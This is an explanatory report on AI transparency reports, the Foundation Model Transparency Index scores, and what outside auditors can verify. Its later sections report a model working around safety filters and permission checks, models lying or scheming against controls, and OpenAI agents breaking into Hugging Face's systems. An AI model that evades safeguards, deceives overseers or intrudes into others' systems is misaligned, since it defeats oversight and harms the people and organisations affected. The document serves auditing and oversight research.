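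But outsiders can also miss important questions. None of the 100 indicators specifically covers how a model behaves when the developer's own staff use it, which is where Anthropic found its model working around safety controls. The list also had no indicator for keeping a database of incidents after release, which Canada's voluntary code already called for. A developer that answered only the listed questions would leave out some of the most useful parts of a modern system card.

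To show what a report might contain, Bommasani and colleagues filled one in with existing disclosures from nine developers. They found information for 82 indicators, but none from any major developer for the other 18. One entry shows why a figure needs a stated method. It gives the "development duration" of Meta's Llama 2 as 3.3 million hours, or about 377 years. Meta's figure was the total time across all its processors, so it measures computing rather than how long development took.

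### Estimating the violations nobody detected

Several indicators concern how a developer enforces its usage policy, the rules on what people may do with a model. A developer can count only the violations it detects, so a rise in that number may mean that users are breaking the rules more often or that the developer is getting better at catching them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the 2024 proposal, had suggested a solution in 2023 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*. A company that wants to know how often something happens does not have to read every conversation, because a small sample is enough. If it picks conversations uniformly at random and has people check them, then:

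Estimated total violations = all conversations × (violations in the sample / conversations in the sample)

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in six months and the company detects 200,000 violations. Reviewers then check 10,000 random conversations and find 50 violations, or 0.5%. The estimated total is 500,000, so the company caught about 40% of them. Because this estimate comes from a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 360,000 to 640,000, and the company could plausibly have caught anywhere from 31% to 56%.

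If the company detects 300,000 violations in the next six months, readers need a new sample to interpret the increase. An estimated total of 500,000 violations would mean that the company now catches 60% of them, while an estimate of 750,000 would mean that abuse has grown and the company still catches only 40%.

Simple random sampling works poorly for rare harms. If 100 of the 100 million conversations involve a serious attempt to make a weapon, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none of them. Finding none would show only that there are probably fewer than about 30,000 such conversations among the 100 million. A company could do better by having software pick out conversations about weapons, checking many of those by hand, and sampling the rest to estimate what the software missed. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expected software to find the relevant conversations and people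 to judge them.

The Digital Services Act, a European Union law on online services, already requires large social media platforms to report a similar figure called recall, which is the share of actual violations that an automated system catches. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci compiled the results for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). Facebook reported 100% accuracy, after rounding, but only 52% recall. Both can be true because most posts break no rules, so a system that flagged nothing would still be right about nearly all of them. YouTube reported 99% accuracy and 0.15% recall for users' posts. That recall is so low that YouTube may have calculated it differently from the other platforms.

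### Overlap with government policies in 2024

Bommasani and colleagues also compared their 100 indicators with the early 2024 versions of six government policies. Most of these policies have since changed or lapsed, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

| Policy | Who would receive the information | Indicators covered | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Public, other companies, government | 30 | Became law in August 2024; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
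| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Public | 20 | A bill that lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
| G7 code of conduct | Public | 12 | Still voluntary; gained a reporting framework in February 2025 |
| Canada's code of conduct | Public, other companies | 9 | Still voluntary; the bill meant to follow it lapsed in January 2025 |
| White House commitments | Public | 7 | Voluntary; the administration that obtained them left office in January 2025 |
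| US executive order on AI | Government only | 5 | Revoked in January 2025 |

The average is 13.8 indicators per policy, although the paper's text gives 10. The policies most often called for descriptions of a model's limitations and of the measures taken against its risks, and for tests of how people could misuse it. Fifty-seven of the indicators, including the wages of people who label data and the enforcement of usage policies, appeared in none of the policies. One person coded each policy and counted a match if the policy addressed the same subject as the indicator, even if it required less precise information.

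Bommasani and colleagues argued that one standard report could save developers money by meeting several governments' requirements at once. Any saving would probably have been limited, because by their count a full report would have covered more than three times as many items as even the EU AI Act. Reporting also takes continuing work from analysts, engineers and lawyers, and they did not estimate the cost.

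The voluntary policies depended on companies continuing to cooperate. CDT (2025), a US digital rights organisation, called voluntary transparency commitments "inherently unstable" and cited a report that Google had broken its 2023 promise to publish reports on all significant new models.

The G7 framework comes closest to putting the proposal into practice. The OECD runs it and sets the questions, which follow the 11 actions in the G7 code. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and a second version opened in May 2026 to attract more organisations, especially smaller ones. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires participants to report at least once a year and attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. The OECD lists participants on its website but does not certify them. Saeri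 and colleagues describe the framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) also gathered each developer's disclosures into one document, which it calls a "rudimentary" transparency report, and published it after the developer had validated it.

### Financial reports and drug safety

Company accounts are also self-reports, but outsiders have much more control over them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires publicly traded companies to file annual and quarterly reports and to disclose sudden events such as bankruptcy. Shared accounting standards determine how companies calculate their figures, and outside auditors check the accounts. A company that files false accounts can face penalties. An AI developer that reports voluntarily can choose whether to publish another report, and no auditor has to see its records.

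This system took a long time to build. Harvard's Ash Center points out that the US laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first standardise financial reports or cover railroads and banks. An outside auditor did not stop the energy company Enron from publishing misleading accounts, and after Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to oversee auditors. A law requiring AI transparency reports would probably need similar amendments.

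Drug regulators also get evidence from people outside the company. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a public database of side effects and medication errors, which held more than 27 million reports by September 2023. Doctors and patients report voluntarily, but a manufacturer that receives such a report must pass it on. The agency's reviewers can then investigate without waiting for the company's next periodic report. As with collections of AI incidents, the number of reports does not show how common a side effect is. Bommasani and colleagues expected AI to need such a system as well as regular reports, because a developer answering a fixed list of questions may not yet know about a new harm.

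### Can readers trust the answers?

Critics object that a company can answer every question falsely and still appear transparent. Bommasani and colleagues accept much of this and describe transparency as only a means to other goals. They reply that their design at least prevents companies from reporting only on subjects that flatter them. This addresses selective reporting but not false answers. They also argue that developers disclosed so little that more transparency was a natural place to start, and that other changes will have to follow.

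The Digital Services Act is a test of how much standard questions help. In February 2026, platforms had to publish their first reports using a common, machine-readable template. They must also file a record of each moderation decision in a public database. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says people can now check the reports against the database on a large scale.

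Trujillo and colleagues used 630 million records to check the reports of eight social media platforms. For actions each platform took on its own initiative against content that broke its terms, they compared the number it reported with the number of records it had filed. Facebook reported 172 million actions and had filed 184 million records, which is fairly close. LinkedIn reported 4 million actions but had filed only about 150,000 records, and YouTube reported 30 million, not counting advertisements, but had filed about 170,000. Some figures were implausible on their own. For example, YouTube claimed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents.

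The platforms had these problems despite a legal duty and a common template, so a voluntary AI report would probably have them too. But the common format made the errors much easier to find, because researchers could use a program to compare the files. A developer that has to give a specific number is more likely to contradict itself than one that writes a general paragraph.

These checks can reveal a mistake but cannot prove that a figure is right, because the platform supplies both numbers. If Facebook had miscounted its decisions and used the same count in both places, the figures would match but still be wrong.

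## What have outside scores of developers' disclosure found?

Outsiders can also score developers' disclosure against a fixed list of questions. The best-known attempt is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published three times. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. In July 2026, the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still listed the December edition as the newest.

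### How the index is made

A company can earn one point for each of 100 indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 are "upstream" (about the resources used to build a model), 30 are about the model itself, and 36 are "downstream" (about its use and effects). The team wrote in a reply on the newsletter AI Snake Oil that all the indicators count equally.

One indicator from the first two editions reads: "For the data used in building the model, is the data size disclosed?" The scoring notes, which Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources* reproduces, require the size in units such as words or tokens, broken down by type of data and precise to one significant figure. AI21 Labs met this standard in 2024 by reporting 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure and lost the point.

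Other indicators cover a company's conduct. In the 2025 edition, a company can earn one point by disclosing how users learn that it trains its model on data from their use of its products, for example by describing a pop-up notice. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI provided no information and scored 0.

The team scores each company on one flagship model. For the 2025 edition it contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to report on themselves: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer, which sells language models to businesses. The team wrote the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, which it considered too important to leave out. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part, and they have no score.

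For the six companies that did not write reports, the researchers searched public sources both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on eight. A careful human search can therefore overlook a good deal, which matters most for the 2023 scores because they rested entirely on public information that the researchers found themselves.

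Two researchers then separately scored each of the 1,300 answers. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could see its scores, object to them and disclose more, which raised the average score by 9.7 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19.

Wan and colleagues disclose that their research centre has partnerships with Google and IBM, and that one of them took a job at Google in October 2025. They state that neither the partnerships nor the job affected the results. Stanford CRFM (2025) has published the reports on all 13 companies, so readers can examine the evidence behind the scores.

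### What companies disclosed in 2025

IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Seven companies scored between 26 and 46. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses, which may want details about data and risks before they build on a model. Companies that let people download their models averaged 50 points, and the rest averaged 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead, since the other three companies with downloadable models (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) averaged 30.

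IBM's score is also for a fairly small model, Granite 3 8B, which IBM estimated had cost about $10 million in total. Writer was the only other company to disclose a cost. Wan and colleagues observe that developers were most secretive about the models that outsiders believe took the most computing to train. IBM has shown that a company can answer nearly every question and stay in business, but it had less to lose than a company whose model cost far more.

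The table gives the average share of points that companies earned on some of the main topics.

| Topic | Average | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Eight companies earned no points for disclosing the data's size, languages or subjects, or for letting others examine or recreate it |
| Usage data | 25% | No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its model |
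| Training compute | 26% | Only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing used in the final training run |
| Impact | 29% | Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI earned no points |
| Risks | 32% | Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release |
| Release | 69% | Every company published its terms of use and a log of changes |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | Every company listed permitted and prohibited uses |

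Companies disclosed most about subjects that help customers use a product or help the company in a legal dispute, and least about what went into the model and what happened after people started using it.

No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, which is the extent to which a model's training data contains the questions used to test it. A model that has seen the questions may score highly by repeating remembered answers, without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their models' abilities, but readers could not tell how far to trust them. Outsiders usually cannot measure the overlap because they do not have the training data. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 30 models and found that developers had reported the overlap for nine, including four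 whose training data they had released under open licences.

### Did transparency really decline?

The two editions measured different things, so the fall from 58 to 41 doesn't necessarily mean that companies became much less transparent. The researchers kept nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Some became harder to satisfy. A company could once earn a point by writing that its language model could generate text, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Others became easier. For example, companies now have to name only their five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

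The companies changed too. Nine appear in both editions, and their scores are a better guide to the trend.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
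| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Average of the nine** | – | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** |

The average for all companies fell by 17.2 points, but the average for these nine fell by only 6.1. The other 11 points, nearly two-thirds of the drop, came from the change in which companies were scored. The five that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

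Part of the remaining fall may come from a change in who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but left them to the researchers in 2025. The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by only 1.9 points, from 56.0 to 54.1. That probably understates the decline, because it excludes Mistral, whose flagship model was one anyone could download in 2024 but was closed in 2025. Refusing to write a report can also be a sign that a company has become less open.

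Stricter indicators may also explain some of the fall, but the total scores cannot show how much. Wan and colleagues found clearer evidence of a decline in several cases where a company stopped disclosing a particular fact. AI21 Labs withdrew its figures for energy use, carbon emissions and total computing. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 described the kinds of harmful request the company had considered, but Meta published no technical report on Llama 4.

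These losses differ in importance. Most readers already knew that OpenAI used Microsoft's computers, but the missing Llama 4 report left many questions unanswered. The change in what Meta disclosed about its chips was hardly a loss. In 2024 Meta disclosed that it had used 16,000 chips of a certain type. In 2025 it gave the type of chip and the total running time, 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips. The 2025 disclosure is more useful for estimating how much computing was used in training.

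A separate paper, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), found that developers reported on environmental impact and bias less often over time, although outside researchers covered bias more thoroughly.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the headline: Meta, Mistral and OpenAI became less transparent, while IBM and Writer became more so. Four other companies' scores changed by fewer than ten points, which new indicators alone could explain. The team's announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), mentions the change in criteria before giving the two averages. Others can easily drop this caveat when they repeat the result, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the decline among its main findings on responsible AI.

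### What companies disclose when somebody asks

The rise from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 is easier to interpret, because *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept all 100 indicators and their standards. The main change was that companies submitted the information themselves and could include facts they had never published. On average, they disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without these disclosures, the average would have been about 44.

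AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75 in about six months. The researchers scored the same model both times, so the gain came from the company publishing more about it, including its first model card. The company Writer disclosed its computing, energy use and emissions. OpenAI, also scored on the same model as before, gained one point. Its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated text because it was inaccurate.

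Some companies, then, had useful information that they didn't publish until researchers who would announce the result asked for it. Something similar happened in 2025 with measures against the theft of model weights. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on the subject, but eight of the 13 companies in the index now described their measures, some for the first time.

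Companies had little to lose by disclosing other new information. Average scores on data labour, the work of people who write or label training data, rose from 17% to 50%. Much of the increase came from three developers that stated they had used no outside workers for this work. The average for the remaining 11 was 36%, and only one of them disclosed what it paid. Scores on access to training data, where disclosure can expose a company to lawsuits, fell from 20% to 7%.

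Asking companies for information also works only if they respond. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted submitted reports (74%), so the figure of 16.6 covers only companies that chose to take part. In 2025, only seven of 23 did (30%). One company that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The researchers can write a report for a company that refuses, as they did for xAI, but they cannot publish facts that only the company knows.

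### Partnership on AI's study of impacts

A second outside group has looked more closely at what companies publish after releasing a model. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 developers and four practices. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, who wrote the report, divided these practices into 19 smaller processes and reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). The 13 developers include Microsoft, Cohere and Stability AI, none of which has a score in the 2025 index.

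The study rates progress between 2025 and 2026, separately for the companies that lead on each practice and for everyone else.

| Practice | Progress by leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on usage | Significant | Limited or moderate (Partnership on AI gives both ratings) |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
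| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The public has learned more about what people use AI for and how it may affect jobs. But nobody outside the companies knows how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers report cases of child sexual abuse material, for example, but they do not report how often people misuse models in other ways. Developers also put more effort into collecting feedback on security flaws than on broader safety concerns.

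The rating of "significant" progress on usage is compatible with the index, in which companies earned only 25% of the points for usage data. The rating describes how far the leaders moved in a year, while the index gives the level that 13 companies had reached by 2025. Anthropic, for example, published an analysis of a million conversations with its chatbot and earned 60% of the points for usage data, while six other companies earned none.

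A company could also complete all 19 processes and still fall short of the practices they support. Partnership on AI acknowledged in an earlier description of the method, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, that the processes do not fully cover those practices.

### Do the scores reward paperwork?

Critics have criticized the index since it first appeared. Within days, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023). The index's team later had him review the indicators for the 2025 edition.

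A common objection is that a company can raise its score by working harder on its answers, and the results partly support this. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, while those that left the reporting to the researchers averaged 25. Wan and colleagues accept that effort strongly affects the scores. They also compared the two groups on six indicators based on information anyone could find, such as downloadable weights or published terms of use. The companies that wrote reports still did better, but by a smaller margin, 4.6 points to 3.5. They were probably more open to begin with, and writing the report widened the gap.

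This is a problem if readers use the scores to judge a company's attitude, but less of one if they want to know what the public can find out. IBM's staff worked through the list and closely followed the researchers' sample answers, so anyone can now read what the company spent on data processing. If an equally open company had been too busy to reply, the public would know less about it.

Equal weighting is a more serious weakness. A company gets one point for publishing its terms of use, which it needs anyway, and one point for describing its training data well enough for others to recreate it, which only IBM did. A company that wanted a better score with the least effort would write up its policies and not describe its training data. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that companies can treat transparency as a game, and cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working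 well once people aim for it. The stricter indicators of 2025 make empty answers less rewarding, but a difficult disclosure still earns no more than an easy one.

### Disclosed, accurate and safe

A company can earn a point even if its answer is wrong. In 2024, for example, Writer reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 910,000 chip-hours. But 1,024 chips running for 74 days would use about 1.8 million, twice as many. The chips may have stood idle half the time, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. The researchers presented these figures as an example of valuable new information, which was consistent with the index's rules because Writer had disclosed them. Publishing the figures also allowed readers to spot the discrepancy.

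A disclosure can also be accurate and describe an unsafe model. IBM earned a point for publishing the results of its risk tests. Its model scored between 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1, where higher is better, in seven categories of harm, such as deception and leaking personal information. IBM would have earned the same point if every score had been 0.2. Outsiders can check the numbers by repeating the tests, because IBM published the code and prompts for them, the only developer to do so. To decide whether the model is safe, they would also have to judge whether 0.81 is good enough for a particular use and whether the seven categories cover the harms that matter. They would need to check the version too, since the results Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite 3.0, while the index lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship.

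Bommasani and colleagues, who created the index, write that transparency is not the same as responsibility, that companies can use it to distract from harder questions, and that it is "not a panacea". They argue that disclosure helps when outside experts, independent auditors and affected communities can use it. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the information, but not a reason to choose the company with the highest score as the safest supplier.

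The total score can mislead someone who cares mainly about safety. Writer scored 72, above Anthropic's 46 and OpenAI's 35. But Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60% of the points for disclosing risks and 80% for disclosing how they reduce them, while Writer earned 40% for both. Writer's lead came largely from what it disclosed about computing, usage and customers.

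## What can an outside auditor establish, and what may the auditor publish?

An auditor can compare a disclosed figure with the company's own records, which the team behind a transparency index can't do. But the company usually decides which records the auditor sees, and it may also limit what the auditor can publish.

### Checking one claim from a system card

Anthropic's system card of September 2026 reports that the company found its model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A completion is a single output from the model. An auditor who wanted to confirm the figure would have to do several things:

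1. **Settle the definition.** The auditor reads the rules that Anthropic's monitoring system follows and checks which actions count as working around a control.
2. **Check the total.** The auditor compares the number of monitored completions with the company's usage logs, because leaving out the riskiest sessions would lower the rate.
3. **Recount the cases.** The auditor reads the completions that the monitor flagged, including any that staff later dismissed as harmless.
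4. **Estimate the misses.** The auditor plants staged violations among the real completions and counts how many the monitor catches.
5. **Confirm the version.** The auditor checks that the completions came from the model the card describes and not from an earlier one.

Suppose Anthropic monitored 10 million completions and found 900 cases, or 0.009%. If the monitor catches 150 of 200 planted violations, it probably catches about 75% of real ones. The true number of cases is then closer to 900 / 0.75 = 1,200, or 0.012%. The card's claim would still be true, because it covers only the cases Anthropic found, but a reader who took it as the rate of misbehaviour would underestimate that rate. The correction assumes that real violations are as easy to spot as planted ones, and a model that hides what it is doing may be harder to catch.

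The auditor could do all this without seeing the model's weights, but would need logs, internal rules, and permission to run tests inside the company's monitoring system.

METR needed similar material when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic supplied unredacted samples of the data behind an earlier system card, a draft of its own internal review, and the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that the assessment would probably depend on. METR could not publish the answers, so readers had to trust its judgement of them.

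A review can also lead a company to revise its document. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. It released both versions of the review with a list of the differences.

Some claims are much harder to confirm than a percentage. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether its models try to subvert its controls. One is that no model attempted this during internal use. A single case would refute that claim, but an auditor who found none would still have to show that the logs were complete and that the search would have caught an attempt.

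### What should an audit examine?

An auditor who checks only a company's published claims will miss risks that the company did not mention. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, decision-making and models it uses only internally. The breach of Hugging Face six months later supports their argument, because most of the agents responsible ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

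The proposal calls for auditors to have access, in proportion to the audit's purpose, to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff. To protect secrets, a company could show some material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

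Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels because audits differ in depth. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier developers. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more unpublished information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

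So a company could pass the most thorough audit now recommended and still have misled the auditor about something important. The levels are useful mainly because they would require auditors to disclose this limit in their reports. Without them, a customer who reads that a company "passed an independent audit" cannot tell whether the auditor did a week of testing or a full inspection.

### How much access does an auditor need?

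An auditor with "black-box" access can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. "Grey-box" access adds some information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to different words. With "white-box" access, the auditor can also examine the model's internals, including its activations (the numbers it calculates in the layers between input and output).

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Some regard black-box access as the minimum, and others consider it too little for a rigorous audit. In one earlier experiment, a team with access to a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. Companies resist giving more access because it could expose trade secrets or private data. Even black-box access can help someone extract training data or copy a model's abilities.

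In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether auditors with less access could make up for it with more data or computing power. They simulated an auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that learns an audit task from examples with known answers. They varied how many of the model's layers the probe could access, how many queries it could use and how large it was. They ran each combination 64 times to separate the effect of these resources from chance.

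| | Fairness gaps | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's task | Estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | Detect when the developer reports the model's answer to a different input | Detect when a language model's reply is a lie |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
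| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Size of probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | More queries and a larger probe | Deeper access | Access to one hidden layer |

**Fairness gaps.** The gap is defined as:

Fairness gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

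With a reasonably large probe, using more queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe reduced that error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Seeing more of the model's layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

**Manipulated answers.** Here, when the auditor asked about one input, the simulated developer instead ran the model on a similar input that produced the opposite prediction and reported that answer. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

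A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, however much data or computing it had. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe was also given the raw number behind the prediction, by another 0.06 with the layer nearest the output, and by another 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. The layer between them added almost nothing. The average still reached only about 0.69, so even an auditor with full access to the layers would often be fooled. More queries per model helped, up to about 100.

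The language models judged whether statements were true, after a hidden instruction to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without access to hidden layers and 0.06 with it. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

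### When can more data replace deeper access?

An auditor who can't see inside a model can still measure some of its properties by collecting more outputs. A fairness gap, for example, is a difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate those averages precisely. If a model approves 50% of one group and 40% of another, 50 queries per group give an estimate of the 10-point gap with a margin of error of about 19 points, which is too large to show whether a gap exists. With 5,000 queries per group, the margin falls to about 2 points.

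In the manipulation test, more data could not replace access, because a bare "yes" does not show which input produced it, however many such answers the auditor collects. An auditor might do better by comparing the reported answers with those that ordinary users received, but the experiment did not include this comparison.

Lie detection falls between these two cases. On average, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 scored with 100 transcripts and one layer. With both 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98. More data could make up for the missing layers with Mistral, but not with the other models. A regulator that tested one model and applied the same access rule to all of them could therefore require too much or too little access.

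Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for auditors should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. This could also make negotiations easier. A company that refuses to open its model might agree to allow thousands more queries, which would be enough for a fairness audit but not for detecting whether a developer reports false answers.

### How far do the simulated audits generalise?

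The lie detectors did not generalise well. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had learned from but only 0.67 on other types. In one of the new tests, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More data usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting new lies, probably because they had learned details of the training examples. An auditor who reported a score of 0.99 on a standard test could therefore give false reassurance about lies that arise in other ways.

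The first two tasks also used very simple classifiers, each with five numbers as input and 56 neurons in its hidden layers, and the data were artificial. These tasks are good for showing why some information is missing from an output, but the exact gains may not carry over to a large language model. The lie experiment used real language models with up to 72 billion parameters, but only one main task and a standard dataset.

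The researchers had an advantage over an auditor because they knew the right answers. Some of their charts show the best of the 64 runs, which an auditor could not identify without those answers. But a better method than their probe might achieve more with the same resources. The researchers also did not vary access to weights, training data, internal documents or staff, which can matter more than activations for judging how a company behaved.

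The manipulation test assumed that the developer had honestly shown the layers behind the answer it reported. A developer could try to fake those layers too, although Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder. An auditor could reduce the risk by running the model on equipment they control or have inspected.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Auditors may need to record how they worked before anyone can judge their conclusions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short document for this purpose. Unlike a model card, an audit card describes the audit itself: who did it, what they examined, how they examined it, what access they had, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the result.

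A real investigation shows why these details matter. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let a small outside team study the agents' behaviour. The team's report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The table shows what an audit card for it might look like.

| Heading | Entry |
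|---|---|
| Auditors | Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety; no payment from OpenAI |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about events from 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July or later |
| Method | AI agents searched the records, and the investigators checked samples by hand |
| Access | Six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and conversations with nine researchers; no queries to the main model |
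| Integrity | OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work |
| Review | OpenAI commented before publication, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They returned twice because the first data had gaps, and they substantially revised the report each time. OpenAI had selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196 from a broader search, including some from the first set. To check for missing records, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded from this that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An auditor who depends on a company for data can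 use this kind of test to detect omissions without seeing everything the company holds.

The investigators had plenty of data and used roughly $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits. But some questions require access to the model, however many transcripts the auditor has. For example, to learn whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, the investigators would have needed to test the model in those circumstances. They could not query it, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either. The question of what the agents would have done in other circumstances was also outside the agreed scope.

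The same was true of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI had handled the incident well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had noticed related activity in late May, but that the leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance. Why the warning did not reach the right people may be the most important question for accountability, and the public has only the company's account of it.

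OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the same day as the outside team's 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026). The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, though readers could easily take the longer report as confirmation of the shorter one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the outside work more modestly, as an assessment of the models' behaviour that informed the company's own analysis.

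The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They noted, for example, that OpenAI had removed context about how the main model had been trained and used, which it considered intellectual property. That information might benefit a rival, but a safety researcher would want it to understand why the model acted as it did.

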